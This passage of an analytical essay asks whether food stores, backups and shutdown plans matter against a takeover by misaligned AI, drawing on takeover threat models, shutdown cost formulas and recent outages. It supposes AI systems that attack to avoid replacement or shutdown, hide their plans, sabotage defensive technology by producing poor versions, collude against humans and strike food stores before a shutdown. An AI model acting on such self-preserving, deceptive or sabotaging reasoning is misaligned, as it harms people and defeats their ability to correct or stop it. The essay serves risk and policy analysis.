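Yudkowsky and Soares's thesis is conditional. An online *Book Review* describes it as a claim about superintelligence built with roughly current techniques under roughly present conditions. In an online supplement, *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, Yudkowsky and Soares add that their book's title does not express complete certainty, though they consider extinction overwhelmingly more likely than survival.

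Yudkowsky and Soares do not base their argument on any particular weapon or plan. Someone playing a much stronger chess program can be confident of losing without being able to predict a single move. This is a good reply to people who think they have found a flaw in one extinction scenario. It is less convincing about the first AI systems that might try to take power, which could be only slightly more capable than their opponents, badly placed, or wrong about their own chances. Lawfare's review of their book treats whether a misaligned AI would succeed as a question they have not settled.

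How much food and shelter could help also depends on why the AI kills people. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* gives three possible reasons. Killing many people might help an AI to win or keep power, its industry might make the Earth uninhabitable, or it might want people dead. Food stores and remote farms could save some lives if the AI only needed to break organised resistance, because it could then ignore a fishing village, but they would be useless if its factories boiled the oceans.

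### What AI still needs from people

In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that losing to a powerful AI could look like everyone on Earth falling over dead in the same second. Jeffrey Heninger replied at AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, that an AI that did this to a society like today's would probably destroy itself too. Data centres need electricity, and people run the power stations and make and install the spare parts. The chips wear out after about five to seven years. Making new ones requires one of the most complicated supply chains in the world, where only a few companies work at each step and much of the knowledge is in engineers' heads.

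Heninger considers several ways an AI might get around this. It might work out how to do all these jobs itself, but it would be risking its survival on skills it had never practised. It could practise first, but people would notice an AI running its own chip factory much more easily than they would notice that its goals were wrong. It could persuade or force the existing workers to continue, but it would need many people in many countries to cooperate. An AI with no long-term goals might not care about surviving, but it would also have less reason to seize power. Heninger accepts that an AI might still destroy itself along with everyone else, as some human murderers do.

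One reader complained that Heninger had not seriously tried to solve these problems from the AI's side, and so had missed some obvious partial solutions. For example, if chips last six years and their ages are evenly spread, half of them would still work after three years without replacements. An AI that no longer had a billion customers to serve could probably manage with far fewer chips, so it could leave the chip factories idle for a long time if it was confident of restarting them later. Electricity is a much more immediate problem, since many power stations would stop within days or weeks without fuel deliveries and staff.

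According to The Spectator, Yudkowsky and Soares accept in their book that a new superintelligence would probably need humans at first. So Heninger's argument is strong against sudden, early extinction, but it does not rule out a takeover in which an AI keeps people alive for as long as it needs their work.

### How soon robots could replace those people

How long that would be depends largely on robots. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, calls AI *self-sufficient* if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after every human had died. It would need to run mines, power stations and chip factories, and repair the robots that worked in them. In January 2026, she wrote in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence that AI might become self-sufficient within five years and was more likely than not to do so within ten.

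The journalist Timothy B. Lee disagrees. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, where he and Cotra compared their forecasts, he put the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at under 10%, and his middle estimate was 50 years. He once visited a company whose delivery robots seemed ready to spread everywhere, but six years later they had not, even though they needed no major breakthrough. A humanoid robot also has to pick things up without crushing them and work for years without constant repairs. Lee adds that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production.

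Cotra thinks that robots' main weakness is their control software rather than their bodies, and that companies will make a lot of money by training AI to do skilled factory work. Google DeepMind has shown general-purpose robots coping with small changes in their surroundings, and she expects this technology to improve meaningfully within a couple of years. If it stagnated, she would expect self-sufficiency by this route to take longer.

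An AI would need much better robots to be self-sufficient. When the two spoke, companies were making thousands of humanoid robots, but Cotra accepted that these were not very useful yet. Small error rates also add up over a long job. A robot that succeeded at each step 95% of the time would complete a 20-step repair without a mistake only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ = 0.36). A capable robot could often correct its own mistakes, but somebody would still have to fix it when it broke. For now, an AI that killed everyone would very probably shut itself down too.

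Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI systems. She wants researchers to work out the real number and track it as it declines. Once it falls to a few thousand, an AI might need to coerce or recruit only a small group.

While an AI still needs millions of human workers, food plans could give those people some bargaining power. Workers who get their meals through a system that the AI controls could strike for only a few days. With three months of grain at home, they could hold out much longer, and a power station might not run that long without them. The AI could still threaten them in other ways, and their advantage would disappear as robots replaced them. Stored food would give people no bargaining power at the later stage Ajeya Cotra describes, when every country relies on a fully automated military and AI systems could trivially take over if they wanted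 to.

### Buterin's case for better defences

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about the arrival of superhuman AI. In its darker ending, a misaligned AI called Consensus-1 gains the trust of governments, builds an enormous robot economy and releases engineered diseases in 2030. Drones then kill the few survivors, including people in bunkers and on submarines.

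Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, published a reply that July. He accepted the arrival of superintelligence for the sake of argument, though he expects it later than 2027. He objected that in the story the attacker becomes enormously more powerful while everyone else's defences stay about the same. Medicine cures cancer and ageing there by 2029, so he thinks people should also have far better protection against disease by then.

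Buterin starts with methods that already exist or are in development. Cleaner indoor air might cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of four, tests with immediate results by a factor of three, and stronger immune defences by 1.5. Multiplying these gives an 18-fold reduction, within his range of 10- to 20-fold. Buterin says this would stop even measles. A person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so an 18-fold reduction would bring that down to one or fewer. A tenfold reduction would leave it between 1.2 and 1.8, and the disease would still spread. His conclusion therefore holds only near the top of his range, and only if the effects of the three measures do not overlap.

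Speed is another difficulty, because Ng and colleagues allowed five years for improvised air filters. Buterin would reply that their estimate is for today's economy. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put filters and sensors in buildings.

He makes similar arguments about hacking and persuasion. Software developers could use AI to find and fix flaws before they release a program, which would eventually favour defenders. People could use a personal AI, running on their own devices and loyal to them, to warn them about manipulation. All of this works only if local authorities, rather than one AI, control physical security, and if the attacker can neither disable every country's defences at once nor control public debate so completely that nobody tries to defend themselves.

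Buterin thinks a good chance that an attack would partly fail could be enough to deter an AI that already has a powerful position, even if humans were not sure to win easily. Whether it is enough depends on what the AI expects if it doesn't attack. Suppose an AI expects a 60% chance of achieving its goals if it never attacks, and expects people to shut it down if an attack fails. It would then attack only if its chance of success were above 60%, so defences that cut this chance from 90% to 50% would deter it. But if the AI expected its developers to replace it next month, waiting might offer only a 10% chance, and it would have a strong reason to attack even with a 50% chance of success.

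Most nuclear winter preparations would do little to deter an attack in this way. Grain stores reduce deaths, but they would hardly change the attacker's odds of winning unless it was relying on hunger.

### The replies from the authors of AI 2027

In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) reposted the essay and replied to it point by point. He agreed that a real conflict would probably be messier than the one in his story, that more time would allow better defences, and that building a single dominant AI is not the only way forward. He also thought that a friendly AI company could block any one method of attack if it prepared carefully.

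His main objection is that no such company may exist by then. In *AI 2027*, the leading American company wrongly believes that its AI is safe. *AI 2027* does not specify what happens to its smaller rivals, but Kokotajlo imagines the leading companies absorbing, partnering with or crushing them. The best remaining AI systems would then all be misaligned, so Buterin's "second-strongest" AI would not be on humanity's side. Even a trustworthy AI six months behind might be too late. A country would also need more than secure networks and clean air to keep its independence. France, for example, would have to defeat an army of robots made by the American and Chinese economies.

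Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, added that the defensive technology would come from AI. If a defence threatened the AI's plans, the AI could fail to produce it or produce a poor version. Yudkowsky asked why, if defence naturally keeps up with attack, nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of delusions that chatbots had encouraged.

Tom Davidson, who also researches AI risk, was more hopeful. He suggested that the company's staff could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and ask human experts for a separate list. A great idea that only the experts listed would be a warning sign. Kokotajlo doubted that people would act on it. He compared the staff to members of the public who want AI companies to accept stronger limits on their power but cannot agree whether a company that does less is acting in bad faith. Davidson also thought that a six-month lead would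 matter less, because building physical infrastructure takes years.

Lukas Finnveden, another researcher, expected several misaligned superintelligences to cooperate against humanity and share the gains. Davidson asked why one of them would not side with humans, since people can offer deals backed by courts and laws. Finnveden supported trying to make such deals but did not think they would reliably prevent a takeover.

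Kokotajlo and Demski's case is stronger if one misaligned AI is far ahead and already has everyone's trust, while Buterin's is stronger if several AI developers stay close in capability and at least one has a system that people can rely on. Which situation is more likely depends on the AI industry, not on the quality of air filters.

Demski's objection applies least to things made before anyone had to trust a powerful AI. An AI in 2030 cannot design a flaw into a respirator or hand pump made in 2026. The simplest nuclear winter preparations have this advantage over the wearable medical devices that Buterin imagines, but they do much less, since a hand pump cannot stop an epidemic or an army.

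### When a takeover fails

The irrelevance argument is about AI systems that succeed in taking over. Redwood Research points out that failed takeover attempts, or earlier attempts to gain some power, might also kill many people. An AI might start a war, shut down power grids or release a disease, and people might then regain control. Food stores, backup power and respirators would be useful to the survivors.

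Preparations could be worthwhile even if most takeover attempts led to extinction. Suppose that one attempt in five failed after causing a famine that threatened 500 million people, and that preparations would save half of them. Preparations would then save an average of 50 million lives per attempt, even if they saved nobody in the other four.

Early takeover attempts are also more likely to fail. An AI with modest abilities, or one that still needed millions of human workers, would have a worse chance of winning than a superintelligence with its own robots. Preparations are therefore most useful against the weaker systems that are likely to come first.

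A long struggle would be harder to prepare for than a short one. While the AI was still active, scattered stocks and plans kept on paper would again be safer than central ones. Preparations might also help people win, because a government that can feed its population is under less pressure to accept an AI's terms.

### Refuges and the chance to rebuild

Some people hope that a small group could hide and survive even a successful attack. A *refuge* is a place built so that the people inside can survive a global catastrophe and help with the recovery, such as a bunker with years of food and a permanent staff. Beckstead (2015) argues in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?* that a refuge is worth building only if a global catastrophe happens, the people inside survive it, and they can then help civilisation recover in a way other survivors could not.

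Beckstead places runaway AI among the "overkill" catastrophes, alongside alien invasion, because a powerful hostile force could easily destroy any survivors, including those in a refuge. Milder disasters would leave so many people and skills that a refuge would be unnecessary. He thinks refuges are more promising for a food crisis or a social collapse. A refuge would add almost nothing to the world's total supplies, but it could keep a well-organised group together with food, tools and the right skills. Even so, he suspects that testing ways to increase food production quickly after a disaster would do more good, which is roughly what ALLFED now works on.

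Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra are more positive in *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes* (2015), concluding that refuges show much promise against a range of catastrophes. This does not undermine Beckstead's point about AI, since a refuge that keeps out a virus may not keep out an enemy that is searching for it.

Some places already work a little like refuges. Beckstead notes that Swiss shelters had room for the whole population and 4.5 months of food, that nuclear submarines can stay underwater for more than 90 days, and that more than 100 largely uncontacted peoples live without modern industry. If an AI killed most people and then broke down because it could not maintain its power supply, survivors might have to stay hidden for months, or for years if some of its machines kept working. Shelters would eventually run out of food, but remote farming and fishing communities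 could keep feeding themselves.

If the danger did end, quite a small population might be able to recover. In 80,000 Hours' *Rebuilding after apocalypse* (2025), Luisa Rodriguez describes studying disasters that would kill 50%, 90% and 99.99% of people. The worst would leave about 800,000 alive, and she found it hard to see how even a nuclear winter would lead to extinction. Researchers writing in Scientific American suggest that a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. They think a nuclear war started by AI would probably leave survivors, but they consider pandemics a plausible extinction threat.

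Survivors also need to be free to rebuild, and here AI differs from most other disasters.

| Outcome | Are there survivors? | Could they rebuild freely? | Value of food, power and radio plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| The takeover fails after mass damage | Probably many | Yes | High |
| The AI wins but later breaks down | Perhaps a few | Yes, once it has stopped | Some, if supplies are scattered and last for years |
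| The AI rules but still needs workers | Many | No | Some, mainly as bargaining power |
| The AI rules, needs nobody and lets people live | Perhaps many | No | Low, since the AI could remove them |
| The AI needs nobody and kills everyone | No | No | None |

Nobody has good estimates of how likely each row is. The last two rows are close to what the irrelevance argument describes. Planners can do the most about the first row, and anything they would need to buy for it they would also want for a war or a pandemic.

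### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control without an attack, and without any single AI planning it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI could fill more of these roles, institutions would have less reason to respond to what people wanted. Losing influence in one area could also weaken people in others. For example, companies that employed few humans could use their profits to shape the law.

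Food reserves would not address the problem in such a world, where shops might be full and the lights might stay on. If many people lost their incomes, free rations and cash payments could keep them fed, as in any other economic collapse, but would not restore their influence. This aid might even make people more dependent if they no longer controlled the systems that made the payments.

Handing work to AI does not by itself permanently disempower people. Sienicki and Sienicki note that people may still have the right to decide, the ability to replace a system, and institutions that can change the arrangement. Disempowerment becomes permanent only when people have no realistic way to regain control. Practical skills and independent infrastructure could help preserve that option. For example, a city whose engineers can run the waterworks by hand can reject a bad contract or a dangerous update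 without losing its water supply.

Few people would notice such skills disappearing. If operators' careers last 30 years and their ages are evenly spread, a utility that stopped training new operators would lose half of them in 15 years. Managers would have good reasons to let this happen, because the automated system would be cheaper and probably make fewer mistakes. Nuclear winter planning gives utilities a separate reason to keep some people in practice, and the same exercises would help prepare for a takeover by misaligned AI.

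These preparations would have a limited effect on politics. A region that can grow its own food and generate its own power still cannot stop a national government from ignoring its voters. Preventing that would take laws, elections and some control over who owns the AI. But voters have a real choice about an AI system only if their country can manage without it, and a government that wanted to switch one off would first need to know how long its people could cope with the loss.

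## Shutting down infrastructure to stop an AI system

Governments might have to switch off data centres, networks or electricity to stop an AI system that nobody controls. They would probably hesitate if the shutdown could starve millions of people, and the delay could be disastrous. Nuclear winter preparations such as stored food, hand pumps and ration plans would reduce the deaths from a shutdown, so leaders might be willing to order one in time. This is the strongest argument that these preparations matter even when an AI system is out of control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) gives the fullest version of it.

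### Extremely costly or impossible

Gruetzemacher uses the definition of loss of control from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers cases where nobody controls an AI system any longer and winning back control would be impossible or extremely costly. If it is impossible, a response plan is useless and only prevention can help. If it is extremely costly, governments need a plan for stopping the system, removing the threat and recovering. Control could not be regained after a completed takeover by AI that needs no human workers, so the argument for preparing for a shutdown applies only to the extremely costly cases.

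Gruetzemacher divides these into adversarial cases, in which an AI system deliberately undermines human control, and accidental ones. In an accident, many automated systems might interact too fast for people to supervise, draining a country's energy or money. For accidents he recommends automatic cut-offs, like those that halt trading when share prices crash. For an adversarial system he recommends increasingly drastic steps, each of which leaders would have to authorise. The most drastic is to shut down power and production, accepting catastrophic damage to prevent something worse. Preparations would save lives in both kinds of case. They can also make leaders more willing to act in adversarial cases, but not in accidental ones, where automatic cut-offs need nobody's approval.

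Gruetzemacher calls food "probably the lowest hanging fruit" because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a catastrophe, although he says no state has acted on their findings. He is right that food is an easy place to start, but other needs would be more urgent. Food matters most if the shutdown lasts for months, and people without clean water, insulin or heating could die long before food ran out. Gruetzemacher also lists medicines and power as priorities, and notes that losing natural gas would be especially dangerous in cold countries in winter.

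### What a shutdown would cost

The cost depends mainly on what governments switch off and for how long.

| What stops | What people would lose first | Preparations that would help |
|---|---|---|
| One company's AI models | Services built on those models | Staff who can work without them |
| Many data centres | Banking, deliveries and medical records | Paper records and vouchers |
| Communication networks | Payments, orders for food and emergency calls | Radios, code sheets and printed supplier lists |
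| Electricity | Water, heating, fuel and refrigeration | Stored grain, hand pumps, diesel reserves and wood gas |

Vermeer (2025), a researcher at the American policy research organisation RAND, examined three of the most extreme options in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*. He considered measures that the United States might be able to use alone and at short notice: disabling electronics with nuclear explosions in space, shutting down the global internet, and releasing specialised AI tools against the rogue system. He told Vox (*How to kill a rogue AI*, 2026) that people suggest such wild options without asking whether they would create as many problems as they solve.

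Using nuclear weapons to stop an AI system could cause enormous damage to power grids, and other nuclear-armed states might mistake it for an attack and retaliate. Vermeer thinks it would make sense only against a threat to the survival of humanity or the US government, and only if people could be sure that it would not do more harm than the threat itself. An internet shutdown would disrupt banks, public safety and the control of industrial equipment. Without preparation, it would cause massive economic harm and significantly reduce people's well-being. Using AI tools against the system would do less damage to infrastructure, but these tools are speculative and people might lose control of them too.

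Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable. He recommends working much harder on prevention, and planning with other countries in advance so that they can respond locally instead of taking one drastic global step. Gruetzemacher peer-reviewed Vermeer's paper and builds on it, so the two sources are not fully independent.

Neither of them estimates how many people a shutdown would kill. A year without power could cause famine where a few weeks probably would not, and leaders might not know in advance how long the shutdown would have to last. Gruetzemacher warns that damage would mount for as long as the threat remained, and that restoring services too early could undo the whole effort. Hungry crowds would put leaders under great pressure to restore them early. Food stores could make a shutdown less deadly and also more likely to succeed, because people could endure it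 for longer.

### When a shutdown is worth its cost

Suppose there is a probability *p* that an out-of-control system will cause a disaster that kills *L* people. A shutdown would kill *C* people and has a chance *s* of preventing the disaster. If leaders wait, the expected number of deaths is *pL*. If they order the shutdown, it is *C* + *p*(1 − *s*)*L*. The shutdown therefore saves lives on average when

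p > C ÷ (s × L)

Suppose a shutdown would kill 800 million people but was certain to prevent a disaster that would kill 8 billion, nearly everyone. Leaders should order it only if the chance of disaster is above 10%. If preparations cut deaths from the shutdown to 80 million, the threshold falls to 1%.

| Chance that the shutdown works | Threshold if it kills 800 million | Threshold if it kills 80 million |
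|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 1% |
| 50% | 20% | 2% |
| 20% | 50% | 5% |

*Illustrative figures, not estimates of any real shutdown.*

The lower rows slightly overstate the case against shutdowns because they count some deaths twice. If a shutdown fails and the disaster then kills everyone, the people who died in the shutdown would have died anyway. Counting them once lowers the 50% figure to about 36% but barely changes the 5% figure.

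Preparations can make a shutdown the better choice, and they can reduce deaths from a shutdown that was already justified. Suppose a shutdown is certain to work. If the chance of disaster is 5%, an unprepared government should wait, with 400 million expected deaths, while a prepared one should act, with 80 million. If the chance is 20%, both should act, and preparations save 720 million people. That is more than the 320 million saved in the first case, even though preparing did not change the decision. So the case for preparing doesn't rest entirely on predicting how leaders will behave.

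Gruetzemacher suggests a rougher rule, that a shutdown is justified once the damage to society is about as great as the damage the shutdown would cause. If the rule counted only damage already done, leaders would wait until an AI system had killed 800 million people before ordering a shutdown that killed 800 million more. The rule works better if leaders apply it to the damage they expect the AI system to cause.

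### False alarms

A lower threshold means more false alarms. If leaders always acted at exactly 1%, on average 99 of every 100 shutdowns would be unnecessary. At 80 million deaths each, the 100 shutdowns would kill 8 billion people, as many as the one disaster they prevented would have killed. The policy would break even, but no society would tolerate it. A long shutdown would also use up the stored grain, so a second one in the same year might kill closer to 800 million people, and the threshold would return to about 10% until farmers had refilled the stores.

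Mistakes about the probability could make preparations harmful. Suppose the true chance of disaster is 0.2%, but frightened officials put it at 2%. An unprepared government would still wait, with 16 million expected deaths. A prepared government would order a shutdown that killed 80 million people. One remedy is to set the threshold well above the break-even point, perhaps at 5%. This would prevent the mistaken shutdown, but the government would also wait if the true risk was 3%, with 240 million expected deaths.

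Judging the probability would be very difficult. In an exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants playing senior US security officials had to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and one of their main needs was to establish who or what was behind it. But waiting for better evidence is also dangerous. In If Anyone Builds It's *Can we just pull the plug?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI smarter than people would hide its plans until it was too late to respond.

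### The shutdown of June 2026

The US government has already forced one shutdown of AI models, though it was much smaller than an infrastructure shutdown. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. They were unavailable worldwide for 18 days, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026).

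The government said a trusted partner had shown how to get around the safeguards and build a cyberweapon. Anthropic said the weakness was narrow, that regulators already knew about it, and that competing models had it too. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) points out that there was no independent technical standard for settling the dispute. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) called the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. The order was meant to prevent cyberattacks, but according to CEPA, a policy institute, it hurt the people who defend against them.

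The episode did not affect power or food supplies, so it doesn't show how many people a larger shutdown would kill. It is better evidence of how such decisions get made. Officials disagreed with a company about one weakness in two models, so they would struggle to agree on whether the chance of a global disaster is 1% or 10%.

Governments might also shut down infrastructure for bad reasons. They already cut off the internet during protests and elections, and they could more easily do so for longer if the population had three months of food. Public fear of AI could also push leaders toward a shutdown. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) cites a poll in which six in ten US adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity. As safeguards, independent experts could review the evidence before a shutdown, and the order could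 expire after a few days unless a legislature or court renewed it. Both safeguards would have to work without the networks that the order switched off.

### Other reasons to hesitate

Fear of famine is only one thing that could delay a shutdown. Yudkowsky and Soares say that companies are reluctant to turn off a source of revenue and have explained away earlier warning signs, for example by saying that a test was artificial. Stockpiling food would not make a company more willing to lose money or believe a warning.

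The law is another obstacle. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) write in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that US federal and state officials could not currently cut the electricity to an escaped AI system both quickly and lawfully. They describe cutting power as a last resort because it is the costliest and least precise response. In their view, it would be most useful against a moderately dangerous system running on identifiable hardware. They think officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles in an emergency that threatened civilisation.

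Their middle case weakens the argument for large food stores. Cutting power to one site, or even one district, would not cause a famine. Local generators and water supplies would matter far more than national grain reserves. Food would become important only in the much larger shutdowns that Gruetzemacher has in mind.

Congress is considering a narrower power in the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). DW explains that the company would disable or slow down its own system, without a physical switch. The bill's sponsor, Ted Lieu, wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Colgan and colleagues object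 that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and include too little detail on how to carry out the decision. The missing detail includes a plan for keeping people alive during a large shutdown.

### Deaths in other countries

A country that prepared only for itself could become too willing to order a shutdown. Suppose one country can cause a worldwide shutdown that would kill 20 million of its 330 million people and 780 million people elsewhere. It then builds food stores that cut its own deaths to 2 million. If the AI disaster would kill everyone and the country's leaders count only their own citizens, the probability of disaster at which they would order a shutdown falls from 6% to 0.6%. If they counted everyone, it would stay close to 10%, because total deaths fall only from 800 million to 782 million.

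Countries that import much of their food and hold small stocks would be at greatest risk. Preparations justify a much lower threshold for a worldwide shutdown only if they reach these countries too. A government that wanted this option could help pay for grain, fuel and radios abroad, and agree in advance on who would be consulted. Gruetzemacher leaves international coordination out of his framework and calls this one of its most significant limitations. He also leaves out how to detect a loss of control and verify that it is real, so his framework cannot provide the value of *p* that the decision depends on.

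### If the backups fail first

A hostile AI system that expected a shutdown might attack food stores and water pumps beforehand. The worst case would be damage that leaders didn't know about. Suppose they order a shutdown at a 2% chance of disaster, believing the shutdown will kill 80 million people, and then find that the stores are ruined and it will kill 800 million. Waiting would have meant 160 million expected deaths, so their trust in the preparations would have led them to choose the deadlier option.

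Leaders need recent reports from people who have opened the grain silos and run the pumps, because stock levels shown on a screen could be false. Spreading supplies across many sites would also help, since somebody would probably notice an attack on a great many of them.

An open attack on food stores would also be evidence of danger. If it raised the estimated chance of disaster from 2% to 20%, leaders would have reason to order a shutdown even at the old threshold of 10%. An AI system acting to avoid a shutdown would therefore run a considerable risk of causing one by attacking the stores. But people also rob and burn warehouses, so officials would have to find out who was responsible.

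### Whether preparations could deter an AI

Gruetzemacher also argues that preparations could deter an AI system from trying to take power at all. A threat to shut down infrastructure is hard to believe if it would kill hundreds of millions of people, but preparations that kept most of them alive would make it more credible. Food stores do little to stop an attack directly, but they could make leaders willing to shut down infrastructure, which might stop it.

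Suppose an AI system expects an 80% chance of taking power if governments hesitate and a 20% chance if they order a shutdown. If it puts the chance of a shutdown at 10%, its overall chance of success is 74% (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). If preparations raise the chance of a shutdown to 80%, its overall chance of success falls to 32%. A system with a 50% chance of achieving its goals peacefully would attack in the first case but not in the second.

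Deterrence works only on an AI system that weighs what it could lose in roughly this way. As Gruetzemacher acknowledges, it can't prevent an accidental loss of control, because the system then has no plan to abandon. It may also fail against a system that misjudges its chances of success.

*More thoughts on the human AGI war*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that a threat to an AI's survival works only if the AI wants to survive, and that developers who could reliably give it that preference might as well give it a preference for not killing people. This is a good objection to plans that require developers to build in a fear of shutdown. It is weaker against Gruetzemacher's argument, because an AI with almost any long-term goal would have a reason to keep running, even if nobody intended it to. But nobody can be sure that a dangerous system would have such a goal, so deterrence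 may be an added benefit of storing food but is a poor main reason to do it.

Stockpiling grain could even backfire, because an AI system that detected it might attack before governments finished. Slow preparations with other obvious uses, such as protection against nuclear winter, would give the system less reason to attack early than a crash programme announced as a step towards shutting it down.

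Preparations also have to be known to deter anything. Governments could publish the total amount of food and fuel in reserve and the results of their drills, while keeping the exact locations only on paper. A region that spent two days a year running its waterworks by hand, paying with vouchers and taking instructions by radio would make the threat more believable than a speech would. The drill would also give leaders a better estimate of *C*, which is now largely a guess.

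## Preparedness systems that all depend on AI

A drill can also reveal that several backups depend on the same thing. A country might buy software for restarting the grid from one company, for sending out grain lorries from another and for translating emergency messages from a third. If all three companies use the same AI model, or rent computers from the same cloud provider, one fault could stop all three at once. In November 2026, several American organisations had a similar problem when their backups failed along with the systems they protected. As far as anyone knows, AI did not cause those failures, but preparedness plans that rely on AI could fail in the same way.

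### How a shared fault cancels out extra backups

The simplest way to estimate the risk of a *common-cause failure*, in which backups fail together because they share a dependency, is the beta-factor model, which the nuclear engineer Karl Fleming proposed in the 1970s for reactor safety systems. Let *Q* be the chance that one backup fails when people need it, and let β be the share of that chance that comes from causes that would disable every backup at once. With *n* similar backups,

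chance that all fail ≈ βQ + ((1 − β)Q)ⁿ

The first term covers the shared causes, and the second covers the bad luck of separate faults happening together.

If three backups each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all three fail together 0.1% of the time (0.1³). If a fifth of each backup's failure risk comes from a shared cause that disables all three, they fail together about 2% of the time (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.08³), or about 20 times as often.

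| Share of risk in common (β) | Two backups | Three backups | Four backups |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 5% | 1.4% | 0.59% | 0.51% |
| 20% | 2.6% | 2.05% | 2.00% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 5.01% | 5.00% |

*Chance that every backup fails, if each one fails 10% of the time.*

When three backups share a fifth of their risk, adding a fourth of the same kind adds almost no protection. Reducing the shared part from 20% to 5% helps far more, as does replacing one of the three with a cruder system that shares no risk with the others. If the third backup is a paper system that fails 30% of the time, the chance that all three fail drops to about 0.8% (the 0.0264 chance that the other two both fail, multiplied by 0.3). The paper system would still be a better choice than a third copy of the software even if it failed three times in four.

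Safety engineers often use values of β between 1% and 10% for duplicated hardware. β is much higher for copies of the same program, because a bug in one copy is in all of them.

### The CrowdStrike update of 2024

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, an American security company, sent a faulty update to computers running its protective software. The software tried to read a 21st piece of data when there were only 20, and the computers crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then the update had disabled about 8.5 million Windows machines, according to Microsoft. These were less than 1% of the world's Windows machines, but they included some at airlines, hospitals, banks and some American emergency call centres.

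Many of the machines crashed every time they restarted, so they could not download a fix. Technicians had to go to them and delete a file by hand. Some organisations had encrypted their disks and kept the recovery keys on servers that had also crashed.

An organisation with a main server and a spare in another city would have lost both if both ran CrowdStrike's software, which it had installed to make itself safer.

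### What failed in November 2026

In *Incidents in the news* (2026), the software engineer Lorin Hochstein lists nine incidents between 12 and 17 November. None of the operators reported a cyberattack.

| Operator | What failed | The explanation given | What is still unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (12 Nov) | Email, Teams, Copilot and other services | A defect in a July update, exposed by heavy load | What problem the July update was meant to fix |
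| FAA, the US aviation regulator (13 Nov) | Radar and radio links at 17 of 22 regional centres | A badly installed router on a faulty fibre line | Whether this preliminary finding will stand |
| Workday (13 Nov) | Payroll and timekeeping | Its recovery site wrote to live databases | Why the site could do so |
| Anthropic (13 Nov) | Some requests to its Claude models | None beyond notices of errors | The cause |
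| United Airlines (16 Nov) | Crew messages and aircraft weight data | A technology problem, not an attack | The cause |
| JPMorgan Chase (16 Nov) | Payments, including transfers to other banks | A software bug in its own hardware systems | What introduced the bug |
| National Security Agency (17 Nov) | An internal classified network | Routine maintenance | Why some systems did not restart |
| Apple (17 Nov) | iCloud, Apple Pay and other services | An internal update | What the update was for |
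| Marriott (17 Nov) | Sign-in on its website and app | A technical issue | The cause |

Microsoft has explained its failure in the most detail. The company has two gateway systems that carry traffic between users and its services, and it described them as independent. Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026) explains that a problem with Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, moved Teams traffic onto the gateway that also handled email, as a backup system is supposed to do. But nearly 14% of that gateway's capacity was out of service, so each remaining server already had to carry about 16% more than usual (1 ÷ 0.86) when the busiest part of the American day began.

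The load triggered the defect from July, and servers began to freeze. Microsoft's systems moved their traffic to healthy servers, which had the same defect and now had more work. Within two hours, more than 80% of the servers had stopped responding. If the traffic had stayed the same, each remaining server would have carried five times its normal share.

Microsoft had introduced the update gradually over several weeks, and it had caused no trouble for more than three months. But engineers had run the load tests on weaker hardware, and the defect was worse on newer machines with more processor cores, according to Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*. The usual tools for undoing a change could not quickly reverse one this old. Waiting traffic immediately overloaded servers that came back, and the automatic recovery system was not built for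 such a widespread failure. The incident lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, according to Redmond (2026), in *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026*.

Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the missing capacity to planned maintenance, whereas the preliminary version mentioned an unrelated issue from the day before. The services it lists as affected include Teams, the AI assistant Copilot, the security product Defender, and Intune, which companies use to manage their staff's devices. A company that planned to switch to Teams if its email failed, and to ask Copilot for help, could have found all three unavailable.

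### The ground stop and the faulty recovery site

The FAA's failure also spread through its backups. Technicians working on an upgrade in El Dorado, Arkansas, failed to install a new router on 21 October. When they returned on 13 November, one of them forced the installation through, although a flaw in the fibre line was stopping the router from configuring itself. The agency's head, Bryan Bedford, told Congress that this set off a flood of messages on a backup copper line, according to Associated Press' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026). Controllers at 17 centres had intermittent trouble with both their primary and backup lines.

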